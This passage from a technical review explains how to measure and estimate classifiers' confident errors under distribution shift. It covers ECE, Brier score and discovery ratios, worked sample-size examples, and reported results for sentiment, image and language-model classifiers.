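Realistic shifts change several things at once. In the chest X-rays that Roschewitz and colleagues use, the scanner, the patients and the proportion of patients with a disease all differ between the source and target domains, so nobody can tell from the error rate alone which change caused the extra errors. Comparing that rate with the error rate on held-back source data gives the combined effect of the changes. The tissue dataset includes 33,560 test images from the three training hospitals. If 6% of confident predictions were wrong on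 those images and 18% were wrong at a new hospital, the change of hospital would account for about 12 percentage points.

### The measures

The simplest measure is the confident-error rate:

confident-error rate = wrong predictions above the threshold / all predictions above the threshold

If only one class is critical, both counts include only predictions of that class. A percentage of confident errors is ambiguous unless the report states its denominator. For example, if a classifier labels 10,000 reviews, 6,000 of them with confidence above the threshold, and 300 of those 6,000 labels are wrong, the rate is 5% of the confident predictions but 3% of all predictions.

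This rate ignores how confident the predictions above the threshold were. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and another 400 have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The second group adds to the error even though the classifier is underconfident there. If all 1,000 predictions went into one bin, their average confidence would be 0.83, their accuracy 0.79 and the ECE only 0.04.

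Roschewitz and colleagues cite this dependence on the bins and sensitivity to small test sets as major limitations. Chance alone can produce a large gap in a bin with few predictions. If a bin holds ten predictions at confidence 0.8, a perfectly calibrated classifier's accuracy in that bin differs from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average.

The Brier score needs no bins. For every input, it adds up the squared differences between the probability p of each label and its true value y, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and then averages over the N inputs:

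Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

With two labels and confidence c, the Brier score is 2(1 − c)² for a correct prediction and 2c² for a wrong one, and lower is better. A wrong prediction scores 1.88 at a confidence of 0.97, about three times the 0.61 it scores at 0.55. The Brier score is also proper, which means that a classifier gets the best average score by giving the true probability. If a kind of review is positive 80% of the time, a predicted probability of 0.8 for "positive" scores 0.32 on average, whereas 0.97 scores 0.38.

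However, the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. A classifier that is right on 90% of predictions and always gives a confidence of 0.97 scores 0.19. This is better than the score of a perfectly calibrated classifier that is right on 80% and always gives 0.8, even though the first classifier is overconfident by 0.07. Anyone testing whether confidence matches accuracy should therefore report ECE along with the Brier score.

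Neither measure shows which label the errors fall on. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, where half of the positive predictions were wrong, the ECE is 0 and the Brier score is 0.18, the same as if the errors were spread evenly.

Maurer and Bennette propose the standardised discovery ratio, which they adapted from a statistic that compares deaths among patients with the number their initial risks would predict. It divides the errors found by the errors that the stated confidences imply:

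standardised discovery ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − c)

The sum is over all predictions the oracle has checked. A ratio of 1 means the classifier made as many errors as its confidences implied, and a ratio of 2 means it made twice as many.

### One test, worked through

In an illustrative test, the oracle checks 1,000 predictions drawn at random from those above the threshold. Their average confidence is 0.90, and 180 are wrong, so the confident-error rate is 18%. The confidences imply 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 errors, so the ratio of actual to expected errors is 1.8. The overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08.

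Another random sample would give a slightly different rate. For an error rate p among n checked predictions, an approximate 95% confidence interval (a statistical term unrelated to the classifier's confidence) is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For this sample, the interval runs from 15.6% to 20.4%, and the ratio's interval runs from 1.56 to 2.04. A calibrated classifier's error rate of 10% is well outside the first interval. If the oracle had checked only 100 predictions and found 18 errors, the interval would run from 10.5% to 25.5%, which barely excludes 10%.

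The interval assumes random sampling. A search algorithm designed to find errors should find more of them than a random sample would, so its results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. A ratio calculated from those results also describes only the predictions the search selected.

Ratios are also hard to compare across confidence levels. At a confidence of 0.65, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.35, or 2.9, even if every prediction is wrong, while at 0.97 it can reach 33. At an average confidence of 0.99, a ratio of 1.8 would mean 18 errors in 1,000 predictions instead of 10, which is a much smaller problem than the 180 instead of 100 it would mean at 0.90.

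### How many labels it takes to rule out a 1% rate

Showing that errors are rare takes more labels than finding that they are common. If 1% of confident predictions are wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 checks without an error rule out a rate of 1% or more at the usual 95% confidence level, whereas 100 rule out only rates of about 3% or more.

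A classifier fails the test if even one of the 299 checks finds an error. Allowing one error requires 473 checks, and allowing two requires 628. The tester should fix these numbers in advance, because someone who keeps adding labels until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad classifier. A good classifier can also fail. One with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without an error.

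A 1% error target makes sense only for very confident predictions. With a threshold of 0.65, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would miss that target unless nearly all its confidences were close to 1.

### Should an expected error count?

Maurer and Bennette object to defining confident errors by a fixed threshold. They call the usual value, 0.65, arbitrary and point out that it counts errors that even a calibrated classifier should make. Finding those errors may show only that the classifier is as reliable as its confidences indicate. In their view, a rational user plans for the expected errors and is harmed by any beyond those, so a search should look for places where errors are more common than the confidences imply.

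The argument depends on whether anyone uses the confidences. Suppose two classifiers each make 1,000 predictions above the threshold. One always gives a confidence of 0.90 and makes 100 errors, for a ratio of 1. The other always gives 0.99 and makes 30 errors, for a ratio of 3. An insurer that sets money aside according to the stated confidences would be better prepared for the 100 errors than for the 30. But if an office simply acts on every label above the threshold, the calibrated classifier causes more than three times as much damage.

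The case for a threshold is strongest in that second situation. Lakkaraju and colleagues have in mind settings such as health care and criminal justice, where an undetected error can be catastrophic. A wrong diagnosis can harm a patient even when the classifier's error rate is as expected.

A threshold is less arbitrary if it follows from costs. If checking a prediction costs r and leaving an error unchecked costs e, a check pays for itself when (1 − c) × e is greater than r. The threshold above which predictions can go unchecked is therefore

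threshold = 1 − r / e

This assumes that the checker is always right. If a check costs 50 pence and an error £10, the threshold is 0.95. A threshold of 0.65 would be right only if a check cost 35% as much as an error, which seems high for reading one review and far too high for many medical decisions.

The formula also assumes that the confidences are calibrated, so Maurer and Bennette's concern applies here too. If predictions with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right only 87% of the time, leaving one unchecked costs £1.30 on average, while checking it costs 50 pence. Someone setting a threshold therefore needs to know how overconfident the classifier is near that threshold, but they can't tell from the ratio alone how many errors will go unchecked. A test should report both the confident-error rate and the ratio.

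### When people disagree about the label

All of these measures assume that each input has one true label. This is often doubtful for sentiment and subjectivity, and some apparent errors are disagreements about the label.

Pang and Lee tested how well people can tell a critic's opinion from the text of a review. The two researchers read pairs of reviews by the same critic, with the ratings removed, and judged whether the first was more positive than the second, less positive or equally positive. They were right on every pair that differed by at least a star and a half, on 83% of pairs that differed by one star, and on 69% of pairs that differed by half a star. Guessing would give 33%. The study was very small, with only two readers, but the results suggest that labels are least reliable near the line between positive and negative.

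Critics also draw the line between positive and negative in different places. Pang and Lee quote Rotten Tomatoes as saying that 2.5 stars out of 4 is always negative for Roger Ebert, while for some other critics it can be positive or negative. The critic Dennis Schwartz writes that the text of a review may suggest a higher or lower grade than the one he gave, a mismatch that a classifier cannot detect from the text alone.

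Even a few wrong labels can distort a test of confident predictions. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20 out of 1,000 confident predictions, and 3% of the test labels are wrong at random. With two possible labels, about 29 correct predictions will look like errors, and wrong labels will hide, on average, fewer than one of the 20 real errors. The test will show about 49 errors, most of them caused by wrong labels.

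If several people label each input, the tester has to decide how to count a split vote. For example, a classifier might label 100 reviews positive with confidence 0.97 when six in ten people call each review positive. By majority vote, it makes no errors. If each prediction instead counts as 0.4 of an error, because four in ten people disagree with it, the classifier makes 40 errors when its confidence predicts 3, and the standardised discovery ratio is 13. Dropping the disputed reviews would avoid the choice, but it would also remove the cases where high confidence is least justified.

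When people disagree about a label, the Brier score can use the share who chose each label in place of the 1 or 0. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used this version to test a common recalibration method that divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number. Dogah chose that number once from single labels and once from the full spread of human votes. The number chosen from single labels gave worse Brier scores in all nine comparisons, by an average of 0.003 for pictures and 0.079 for language.

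The language task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure doesn't apply directly to sentiment or subjectivity. The examples were also unusually ambiguous, and the models were right only 50–53% of the time on half of the language comparisons. Two of the three models did much better on the other half, but the differences there were still between 0.045 and 0.053. Disagreement therefore seems to matter much more for this language task than for naming objects in pictures.

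A practical remedy is to have several people re-read every apparent error. In the example with 49, this would bring the count close to the true 20. But it works only if the label mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's own. In Pang04 the two may well coincide, because the classifier learns from labels based on the source website. If a snippet from Rotten Tomatoes only states when a film opens, it is still labelled "subjective", and the classifier probably predicts the same label, so the re-readers never see the mistake. To find such cases, someone also has to re-read a random sample of the predictions counted as correct.

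## How often confident errors have been found

The four classic datasets do not show how common confident errors are in practice. For Pang04, Pang05 and Kaggle13, researchers deleted part of the training data so that the classifier would make confident errors for a search algorithm to find. The error rate therefore depends on what they deleted.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 60% of its confident predictions about a missing group and on 5% of its other confident predictions. If the group accounts for 10% of the confident predictions, the overall rate is 10.5%. If it accounts for 2%, the rate is 6.1%. In Pang04 and Pang05, the deletions were chosen at random, so a different draw would probably have given a different rate.

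McAuley15 is the exception because researchers did not create the difference between its electronics reviews and book reviews. An error rate on it measures performance under a naturally occurring shift, but only for one simple classifier and one pair of product categories.

### Where the overconfidence lies

The four datasets are more useful for showing the confidence levels at which a classifier goes wrong. Maurer and Bennette fitted a smooth curve to the test predictions for each dataset to estimate accuracy at every level of confidence.

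On Pang04 and Pang05, overconfidence was highest just above the threshold of 0.65, although the Pang05 classifier was also overconfident at most other levels. On McAuley15, overconfidence was highest among the very confident predictions. On Kaggle13, it had several peaks and was also worst in the higher confidence range. The pattern does not seem to depend on the task, since Pang05 and McAuley15 are both sentiment datasets but their overconfidence peaked at different confidence levels.

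Text length may explain part of the difference between those two. The Pang05 texts are short snippets, while a book review can run to several paragraphs, and adding up more word weights can produce more extreme scores.

The effect of raising the confidence threshold depends on the dataset. Moving it from 0.65 to 0.90 would remove the most overconfident predictions on Pang04, but on McAuley15 it would keep them and discard less overconfident ones.

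The same amount of overconfidence also raises the error rate by a larger factor when confidence is higher. With an overconfidence of 0.15, 50% of predictions made at a confidence of 0.65 are wrong, instead of the expected 35%. At a confidence of 0.95, 20% are wrong instead of 5%, which is four times as many as the user expects.

### What accuracy and calibration error can establish

Many studies of shift report only accuracy or expected calibration error (ECE), which put limits on the number of confident errors but do not give the exact number.

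A classifier's accuracy sets an upper limit on how often it makes confident errors. If it is right on 72% of inputs, at most 28% of its predictions can be confident errors. The figure could be zero if the classifier had low confidence every time it was wrong.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how well their confidence matches it. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then tested it on three other question sets, including CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. Twelve fine-tuning methods gave accuracies between 71.0% and 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, but their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12.5% to 27.9%.

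Accuracy and ECE together can sometimes also give a lower limit on how often confident errors occur. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama3-8B had an accuracy of 0.721 and an ECE of 0.254 on CommonsenseQA, so under that assumption its average confidence would be 0.975, only 0.025 short of certainty.

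A prediction with a confidence of 0.65 or less falls short of certainty by at least 0.35. At most 0.025 / 0.35, or about 7%, of the predictions can be that low without dragging the average down too far. Since 28% of the predictions are wrong, at least 21% of all predictions must be errors made with confidence above 0.65. In general,

share of confident errors ≥ (1 − accuracy) − (1 − accuracy − ECE) / (1 − threshold)

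The limit is useful only for a model that is nearly certain of almost everything. With a threshold of 0.95, the formula gives a negative number for the same test, so it rules nothing out. The limit also assumes that the model is overconfident at every confidence level. ECE counts underconfidence too, so if some of the 25.4% came from underconfident predictions, the average confidence would be lower and the limit weaker.

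A high calibration error after a change of dataset also does not prove that the change caused it. The same model, fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, had an ECE of 6.5% on ARC-Easy and 18.3% on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. But when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE there was still 17.2%. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the ECE was 6.7% for the model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy and 6.4% for the one fine-tuned on SciQ. Most of the calibration error on both ARC-Challenge and SciQ was therefore present even when the model was fine-tuned and tested on the same dataset.

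### Images

The image results are mostly indirect in this way. One often-cited older study is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019). Xie and colleagues cite it for the finding that methods for recalibrating an already trained classifier perform poorly under shift. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, cites it for the more general point that a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated when the data change.

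In a newer test of this kind, Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in ten and a hundred classes. They then tested it on copies of the pictures damaged to increasing degrees by noise, blur, compression artefacts or altered brightness. They measured ECE, which does not give the share of confident predictions that were wrong.

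On the undamaged pictures, accuracy was 94.6% for CIFAR-10 and 76.8% for CIFAR-100, and ECE was 3.4% and 9.2% respectively. Confident errors can therefore make up at most 5.4% and 23.2% of all predictions on those pictures. These limits do not apply to the damaged pictures, where accuracy may be much lower. The formula for the lower limit is not useful there either, because even on the undamaged pictures it gives negative numbers at a threshold of 0.65.

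The amount of training also affects how common confident errors are. ResNet-50 reached its lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10 after about 60 of its 200 passes through the training data. By the end, its accuracy was higher but its calibration was worse, and it classified many pictures with high confidence that it had earlier classified with low confidence.

Pictures from classes that a network was not trained on give a more direct figure, because every label the network gives them is wrong. Xie and colleagues chose a cut-off that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and applied it to pictures from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred different classes. With ordinary training, 61% of the CIFAR-100 pictures passed, so a user relying on this cut-off would accept wrong labels for most of them.

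The 61% result fits the older test by Hein and colleagues, in which at least 43% of the house numbers got a wrong label with confidence above 0.65. The two percentages can't be compared directly because the 61% is based on a cut-off chosen to keep familiar pictures, while the 43% is based on a fixed probability.

Neither test resembles the most common practical case, in which the classes stay the same but the camera, the hospital or the country changes. Roschewitz and colleagues studied such natural shifts but focused on calibration. This evidence also leaves out large pretrained image models. Xie and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, but used ResNet-50 for the damaged pictures.

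### From film reviews to social media posts

The evidence is best for sentiment classifiers. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, Schmaltz (2025) measured the accuracy of predictions made with at least 0.95 confidence, first on film reviews and then on social media posts. The confident-error rate is 1 minus that accuracy.

The posts came from SemEval-2017, a language analysis competition. Schmaltz removed the neutral posts and balanced the rest, which left 4,750, half of them positive. The film-review test set had 1,583 reviews. The posts are shorter than the reviews, cover other topics and use a different style.

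Two of the classifiers were language models used without further training, Phi-3.5 with 3.8 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7B with 47 billion. Schmaltz used softmax to convert the scores each model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word into probabilities. On film reviews, each model was wrong on 7% of its confident predictions. On the posts, Phi-3.5 was wrong on 22% and Mixtral on 32%.

A calibrated classifier would be wrong on at most 5% of predictions with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Mixtral therefore made at least six times as many errors on the posts as its confidence implied, and Phi-3.5 at least four times as many. Both models were almost as confident on the posts as on the reviews. Phi-3.5 had a confidence of at least 0.95 on 98% of the reviews and 96% of the posts, and Mixtral on practically all of both.

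Neither model was trained specifically on the film reviews, so the test does not strictly show a classifier leaving its source domain. The reviews have been public since 2011, and both models' pretraining data may have included some of them. The result is much the same for a user, because anyone who had checked either model on film reviews would have expected about 7% of its confident labels to be wrong.

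Nearly all the errors were positive posts that the models labelled negative. The rate therefore depends heavily on which label counts as the critical class:

| Model | Predicted label | Wrong on film reviews | Wrong on posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Negative | 12% | 30% |
| Phi-3.5 | Positive | 2% | 1% |
| Mixtral | Negative | 11% | 39% |
| Mixtral | Positive | 2% | Under 1% |

Well over a third of Mixtral's confident "negative" labels were wrong, which a company looking for complaints would notice. A company collecting praise would have no reason to distrust the model, although it would miss most of the praise.

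The overall rate also depends on the balance of the test set. Mixtral was wrong on 65% of the positive posts it labelled confidently and on almost none of the negative ones. The overall rate of 32% is for an even split of positive and negative posts, which a real stream of posts seldom has. If Mixtral's results on each kind of post had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 13% with 20% positive posts and about 52% with 80%.

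Removing the neutral posts probably made the test easier. In practice, a two-label classifier has to call neutral posts positive or negative, and many of those labels would be wrong or at least arbitrary.

Mistakes in the test labels are unlikely to explain much of the result. If annotators had often swapped the two labels at random, Phi-3.5 would also appear to misclassify some posts labelled negative, but it classified nearly all of those as negative. Many posts labelled positive may still have been so mild that a stricter reader would have called them neutral.

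### The effect of training on the film reviews

Schmaltz also used labelled film reviews to train a small network on top of each language model, leaving the model itself unchanged. This is a true case of unadapted transfer, and the results look quite different.

On film reviews, both trained classifiers were wrong on only about 1% of their confident predictions. On the posts, the rate was 15% for the one based on Phi-3.5 and 13% for the one based on Mixtral. But they gave a confidence of 0.95 or more to only about 10% of the posts, compared with more than 80% of the reviews.

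Errors became more than ten times as common among confident predictions, but confident errors stayed between 1% and 2% of all posts because the trained classifiers made so few confident predictions. The untrained models made confident errors on 21% and 32% of all posts. If people checked every prediction with confidence below 0.95, far fewer errors would get through with the trained classifiers, but people would have to check nine posts out of ten.

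*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) reports an intermediate result from an earlier version of the test. It used a model with 1.2 billion parameters and again trained an extra network on the film reviews. Overall accuracy dropped from 96.8% on reviews to 69.3% on posts. Confident predictions fell from 87% of the total to 46%, and the share of them that were wrong rose from 1.1% to 13.9%, so about 6% of all posts got a confident wrong label. Confidence fell a lot, but much too little to match the fall in accuracy.

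Which class will have more errors is harder to predict than how many errors there will be. Without training, Phi-3.5 was confidently wrong mostly on positive posts. After training on film reviews, it was right on 96% of the positive posts it labelled confidently and on only 57% of the negative ones. In the earlier test, two versions of the extra network, trained on the same reviews with different methods, also erred in opposite directions, with one labelling 39% of all positive posts correctly and the other 97%. Someone who chooses a critical class before seeing any labelled posts could easily pick the class with few errors.

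The trained classifiers' rates are less precise than those of the untrained models because they are based on fewer predictions. With about 475 confident predictions, a rate of 15% has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points either way. An independent repetition would also be useful because Schmaltz works for Reexpress AI, which has software related to the method the papers propose, and these classifiers are the baselines that method has to beat. However, the baselines are ordinary, and confident errors increased greatly in both versions of the test.

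### Other tests of language models

Distribution shift doesn't always reduce accuracy. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) tested sentiment classifiers on social media text and on paraphrases written by a language model. The classifiers were more accurate on the paraphrases. One plausible reason is that the paraphrases express the sentiment more plainly.

A classifier can become more accurate and still make more confident errors. Suppose its accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, while the share of its predictions with confidence above 0.95 rises from half to nearly all. If 5% of the confident predictions were wrong before, confident errors made up 2.5% of all predictions. After the change, they could make up nearly 15%.

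Moreo trains three older language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on reviews from one site (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp) and tests them on reviews from another. The accuracies put an upper bound on the share of predictions that were confident errors, but they do not show how many of the errors were confident.

The closest available measurement for a larger model comes from exam questions. Schmaltz gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects, and from the harder MMLU-Pro. The model's probability for its chosen answer was at least 0.95 on 74% of the MMLU questions and 51% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Of these confident answers, 7.9% were wrong on MMLU and 13.0% were wrong on MMLU-Pro.

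Schmaltz also asked GPT-4o to state its confidence as a number. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.95, 4.7% were wrong on MMLU, about what a calibrated model would produce, but 14.3% were wrong on MMLU-Pro. Testing only on MMLU would have given good evidence that the stated confidence was reliable, but it was much less reliable on MMLU-Pro's harder questions. Schmaltz found mistakes in the answer key for MMLU-Pro's computer science section, so a few of the apparent errors may come from the key rather than the model.

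The fall in confidence can also be very uneven between classes. Schmaltz trained a classifier based on Phi-3.5 to judge whether short factual statements are true or false. The training statements were built from templates, while the 245 test statements began as language model output. The classifier was confident about roughly 100 of the test statements and wrong on 13% of those, but it labelled about 60% of the 20 or so false statements in that group as true. The sample is tiny, but for anyone using the classifier to catch false claims, the error rate on false statements matters far more than the overall 13%.

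*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) reports calibration figures for somewhat newer models, which learn a classification task from a handful of labelled examples in the prompt. The paper uses a smoothed version of ECE and does not test a change of domain. With prompt examples chosen at random, the average error over eight tasks was 25.7% for Phi-4-mini, 20.9% for Gemma-4-E4B and 10.2% for Qwen-3.5-9B. Gemini-2.5-Flash had an error of 12.2% on four tasks.

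None of the eight tasks involves classifying sentiment or subjectivity. The closest is identifying sentences in Amazon reviews that describe something that did not happen, such as a customer wishing they had liked a product. The error on this task was 4.9% for Qwen, 7.8% for Gemini, 14.2% for Gemma and 15.3% for Phi-4-mini.

Phi-4-mini's calibration error varied widely between tasks. It was 15.3% on Amazon reviews and 46.5% on Wildguard, a test of recognising harmful prompts. If the model was overconfident throughout, at least 46.5% of its Wildguard predictions were wrong, because confidence cannot exceed 100%.

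Prompt examples that resembled the new input reduced the average error for all four models, for instance from 25.7% to 18.3% for Phi-4-mini, but on the Amazon reviews they increased the error for three of the four, including Gemini. A user who changes the prompt therefore needs to measure confidence again, even if the model and the data stay the same.

### Subjectivity

Pang and Lee's word-based subjectivity classifier classified 92% of the sentences in Pang04 correctly, so at most 8% of its predictions there could be confident errors. Pang04 is the source domain, so this limit does not apply to news articles.

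Maurer and Bennette found that overconfidence on Pang04 was highest at confidence just above 0.65. This is only limited evidence that subjectivity classifiers are fairly safe at high confidence, because it comes from a classifier based on single words, tested after one random branch of the training data was deleted. The sentiment results are another reason for caution. Overconfidence followed a similar pattern on Pang05, yet the film-review classifiers still made many errors above 0.95 confidence on social media posts.

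Differences in labelling rules could produce high rates of confident error on their own. Under the rules of the CheckThat! fact-checking competition, a sentence that only reports someone else's opinion is objective. If 12% of a newspaper's sentences are of this kind, a classifier that confidently calls them all subjective would have a confident-error rate of 12%, even if it were confident and right about every other sentence.

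CheckThat! would be a good place to measure confident errors. Its organisers already have true labels for the test sentences, so they would need only each entry's probabilities to calculate a confident-error rate at any threshold. A test in a language absent from the training data would also be a natural shift, so nothing would need to be deleted to create one. Rankings based on predicted labels alone don't measure this rate, because two entries can predict identical labels with very different confidences.

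A newsroom can also measure how often confident predictions are wrong, with moderate effort. If the true rate is about 10%, checking a random sample of roughly 385 confident predictions would estimate it to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The editors would first have to agree on what counts as subjective.

### The figures side by side

The rates in this table are shares of confident predictions. Where a row gives two numbers, the first is for the original data and the second for the new data.

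| Task and change of data | Classifier | Threshold | Wrong among confident predictions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, film reviews to posts | Phi-3.5, no extra training | 0.95 | 7%, 22% | Schmaltz |
| Same | Mixtral, no extra training | 0.95 | 7%, 32% | Schmaltz |
| Same | Phi-3.5, trained on reviews | 0.95 | 1%, 15% | Schmaltz |
| Same | Mixtral, trained on reviews | 0.95 | 1%, 13% | Schmaltz |
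| Same | Model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on reviews | 0.95 | 1.1%, 13.9% | Schmaltz |
| Sentiment, electronics to books | Word weights | 0.65 | No rate; most overconfident at high confidence | Maurer and Bennette |
| Images, animals and vehicles to house numbers | Small network | 0.65 | All wrong on the new data, covering at least 43% of the pictures | Hein and colleagues |
| Images, intact to damaged | ResNet-50 | None | No rate; calibration error only | Xie and colleagues |
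| Subjectivity, after deleting training data | Word weights | 0.65 | No rate; most overconfident just above the threshold | Maurer and Bennette |
| Exam questions, MMLU to MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 7.9%, 13.0% | Schmaltz |
| Science to everyday questions | Llama3-8B | 0.65 | At least 22% on the new data, if overconfident at every level | Calculated from Xie and colleagues |

Only the six rows with a threshold of 0.95 and two percentages are directly comparable, and five of them describe the same change from film reviews to posts. Their rates can't be converted to a threshold of 0.65 without the individual predictions, because a lower threshold adds predictions that even a calibrated classifier would often get wrong. The table has no rate for subjectivity classifiers or for a natural shift in images, such as a new hospital or camera, so anyone who needs one of those rates will have to estimate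 it from their own data.

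## Checking a batch of new data without labels

New data usually arrive without labels, but a batch of unlabelled reviews or pictures can still show whether the data have changed since training and be used to estimate the classifier's accuracy. Every such estimate depends on an assumption about the shift, and confident errors are the ones it is most likely to miss.

### Testing whether the data have changed

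A two-sample test compares the new batch with source inputs held back from training. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The usual threshold for reporting a shift is a p-value below 0.05, so about one test in twenty gives a false alarm when nothing has changed.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one number per input, such as the probability that a sentiment classifier gives to "positive". For every possible value, it compares the share of held-back inputs at or below that value with the share of new inputs, and it uses the largest gap. Suppose 30% of the held-back reviews and 45% of the new ones have a probability of 0.2 or less, and the gap is smaller everywhere else. With 100 reviews in each sample, the gap has to exceed about 19 percentage points to count as a shift, so the test would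 not report this 15-point gap. With 1,000 in each sample, any gap above 6 points counts.

A picture consists of thousands of numbers, so testers often reduce it to a few before testing. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared tests on the raw pixels, the features learned by an autoencoder (a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it), and the classifier's own outputs. When several numbers represented each picture, they tested each number separately and divided the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. They also trained a domain classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures, and reported a shift if it did better than guessing on pictures it had not seen.

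The researchers altered small pictures of digits, animals and vehicles by adding noise, rotating or zooming them, making changes designed to fool a network, or removing part of one class. The table shows how often each test detected a shift, averaged over all these changes:

| What the test compares | 10 pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
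| Autoencoder features | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| The classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Output of a domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

On average, the classifier's probabilities worked best at every sample size, and anyone who runs a classifier already has them. But detection rates varied widely. With 100 pictures, this test detected strong rotations and zooms 70% of the time, but the removal of pictures from one class only 7% of the time. When a change affected just a tenth of the pictures, the test detected it 25% of the time with 100 pictures and 54% with 1,000. A change of that size can lower accuracy by up to ten percentage points if the classifier gets all the affected pictures wrong.

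### Harmless shifts and undetected ones

Some shifts that a test detects are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects taken from all sides, with one half of the circle as the source domain and the other half as the target. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The researchers also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which made no important difference to the classifier. With enough data, a test will detect many such differences.

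A harmful shift can also go undetected. For example, no test on the inputs can reveal a concept shift that leaves them unchanged.

A test on the classifier's probabilities can also miss a shift that lowers accuracy. If white dogs replaced an equal number of light-coloured cats that had a dog-like outline, the two-feature classifier's probabilities would stay the same while its accuracy fell. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are possible but suspect they are very rare unless someone constructs them. An exact match is probably rare, but a partial match is more plausible with confident errors, because their probabilities look like those of correct predictions.

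The size of a detected shift is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy a classifier loses. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the accuracy of twelve image classifiers from several measures of distance between source and target pictures. They fitted the predictions on artificially altered pictures and tested them on natural shifts, such as photographs collected later, video frames and sketches. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points, and measures based on how well a domain classifier separates the two sets did not do significantly better.

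### Four ways to estimate accuracy

The classifier's confidence is more useful. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the **average confidence** on the new batch, which is too high by the amount the classifier is overconfident on that batch.

The **difference of confidences**, which Guillory and colleagues propose, corrects for the overconfidence already present in the source domain:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

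Suppose the classifier has 92% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.96 on source data, and an average confidence of 0.85 on the new batch. Confidence has dropped by 11 points, so the estimated accuracy on the new batch is 92 − 11 = 81%. The researchers' preferred version also uses labelled examples of other shifts to learn how much accuracy falls for each point that confidence falls. If accuracy fell twice as fast as confidence in those examples, the estimate would be 92 − 22 = 70%.

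Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose **average thresholded confidence**, which counts predictions instead of averaging their confidence. The user calculates a cut-off from held-back source data so that the share of predictions with confidence below it equals the source error rate. The share of new predictions below the same cut-off is the estimated error rate on the new data. This cut-off is separate from the threshold that defines a confident error.

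The last approach uses **agreement between models**. The simplest version trains the same network twice with different random settings and uses the share of new inputs on which the two copies disagree as an estimate of the error rate. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a larger collection of networks. When agreement on the target data is plotted against agreement on the source data for many pairs of networks, the points form a straight line. The paper reports that target accuracy plotted against source accuracy often follows nearly the same line, so the line can be fitted without target labels and then used to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

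For example, suppose that pairs of networks which agree on 90% of source inputs agree on 75% of target inputs, and that pairs which agree on 94% of source inputs agree on 81% of target inputs. The line through these points is

target value = 1.5 × source value − 0.6

A network with a source accuracy of 92% would then have an estimated target accuracy of 78%. If the agreement points do not form a line, the user knows not to rely on the method. The paper does not claim that the pattern always holds.

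### Errors above the cut-off

In a hypothetical example of thresholded confidence, a sentiment classifier is right on 92% of 1,000 held-back reviews. The cut-off is set at 0.71 because 80 of those reviews have confidence below it, which matches the classifier's 8% error rate. In a new batch of 1,000 reviews, 250 have confidence below 0.71, so the method estimates an accuracy of 75%, though this estimate can be wrong.

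The cut-off doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Of the 80 held-back reviews below it, perhaps 45 are wrong and 35 are right, which means that another 35 errors lie above it. The estimate is correct for the held-back reviews only because the two groups of 35 cancel out. On any batch,

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share of errors above the cut-off − share of correct predictions below it

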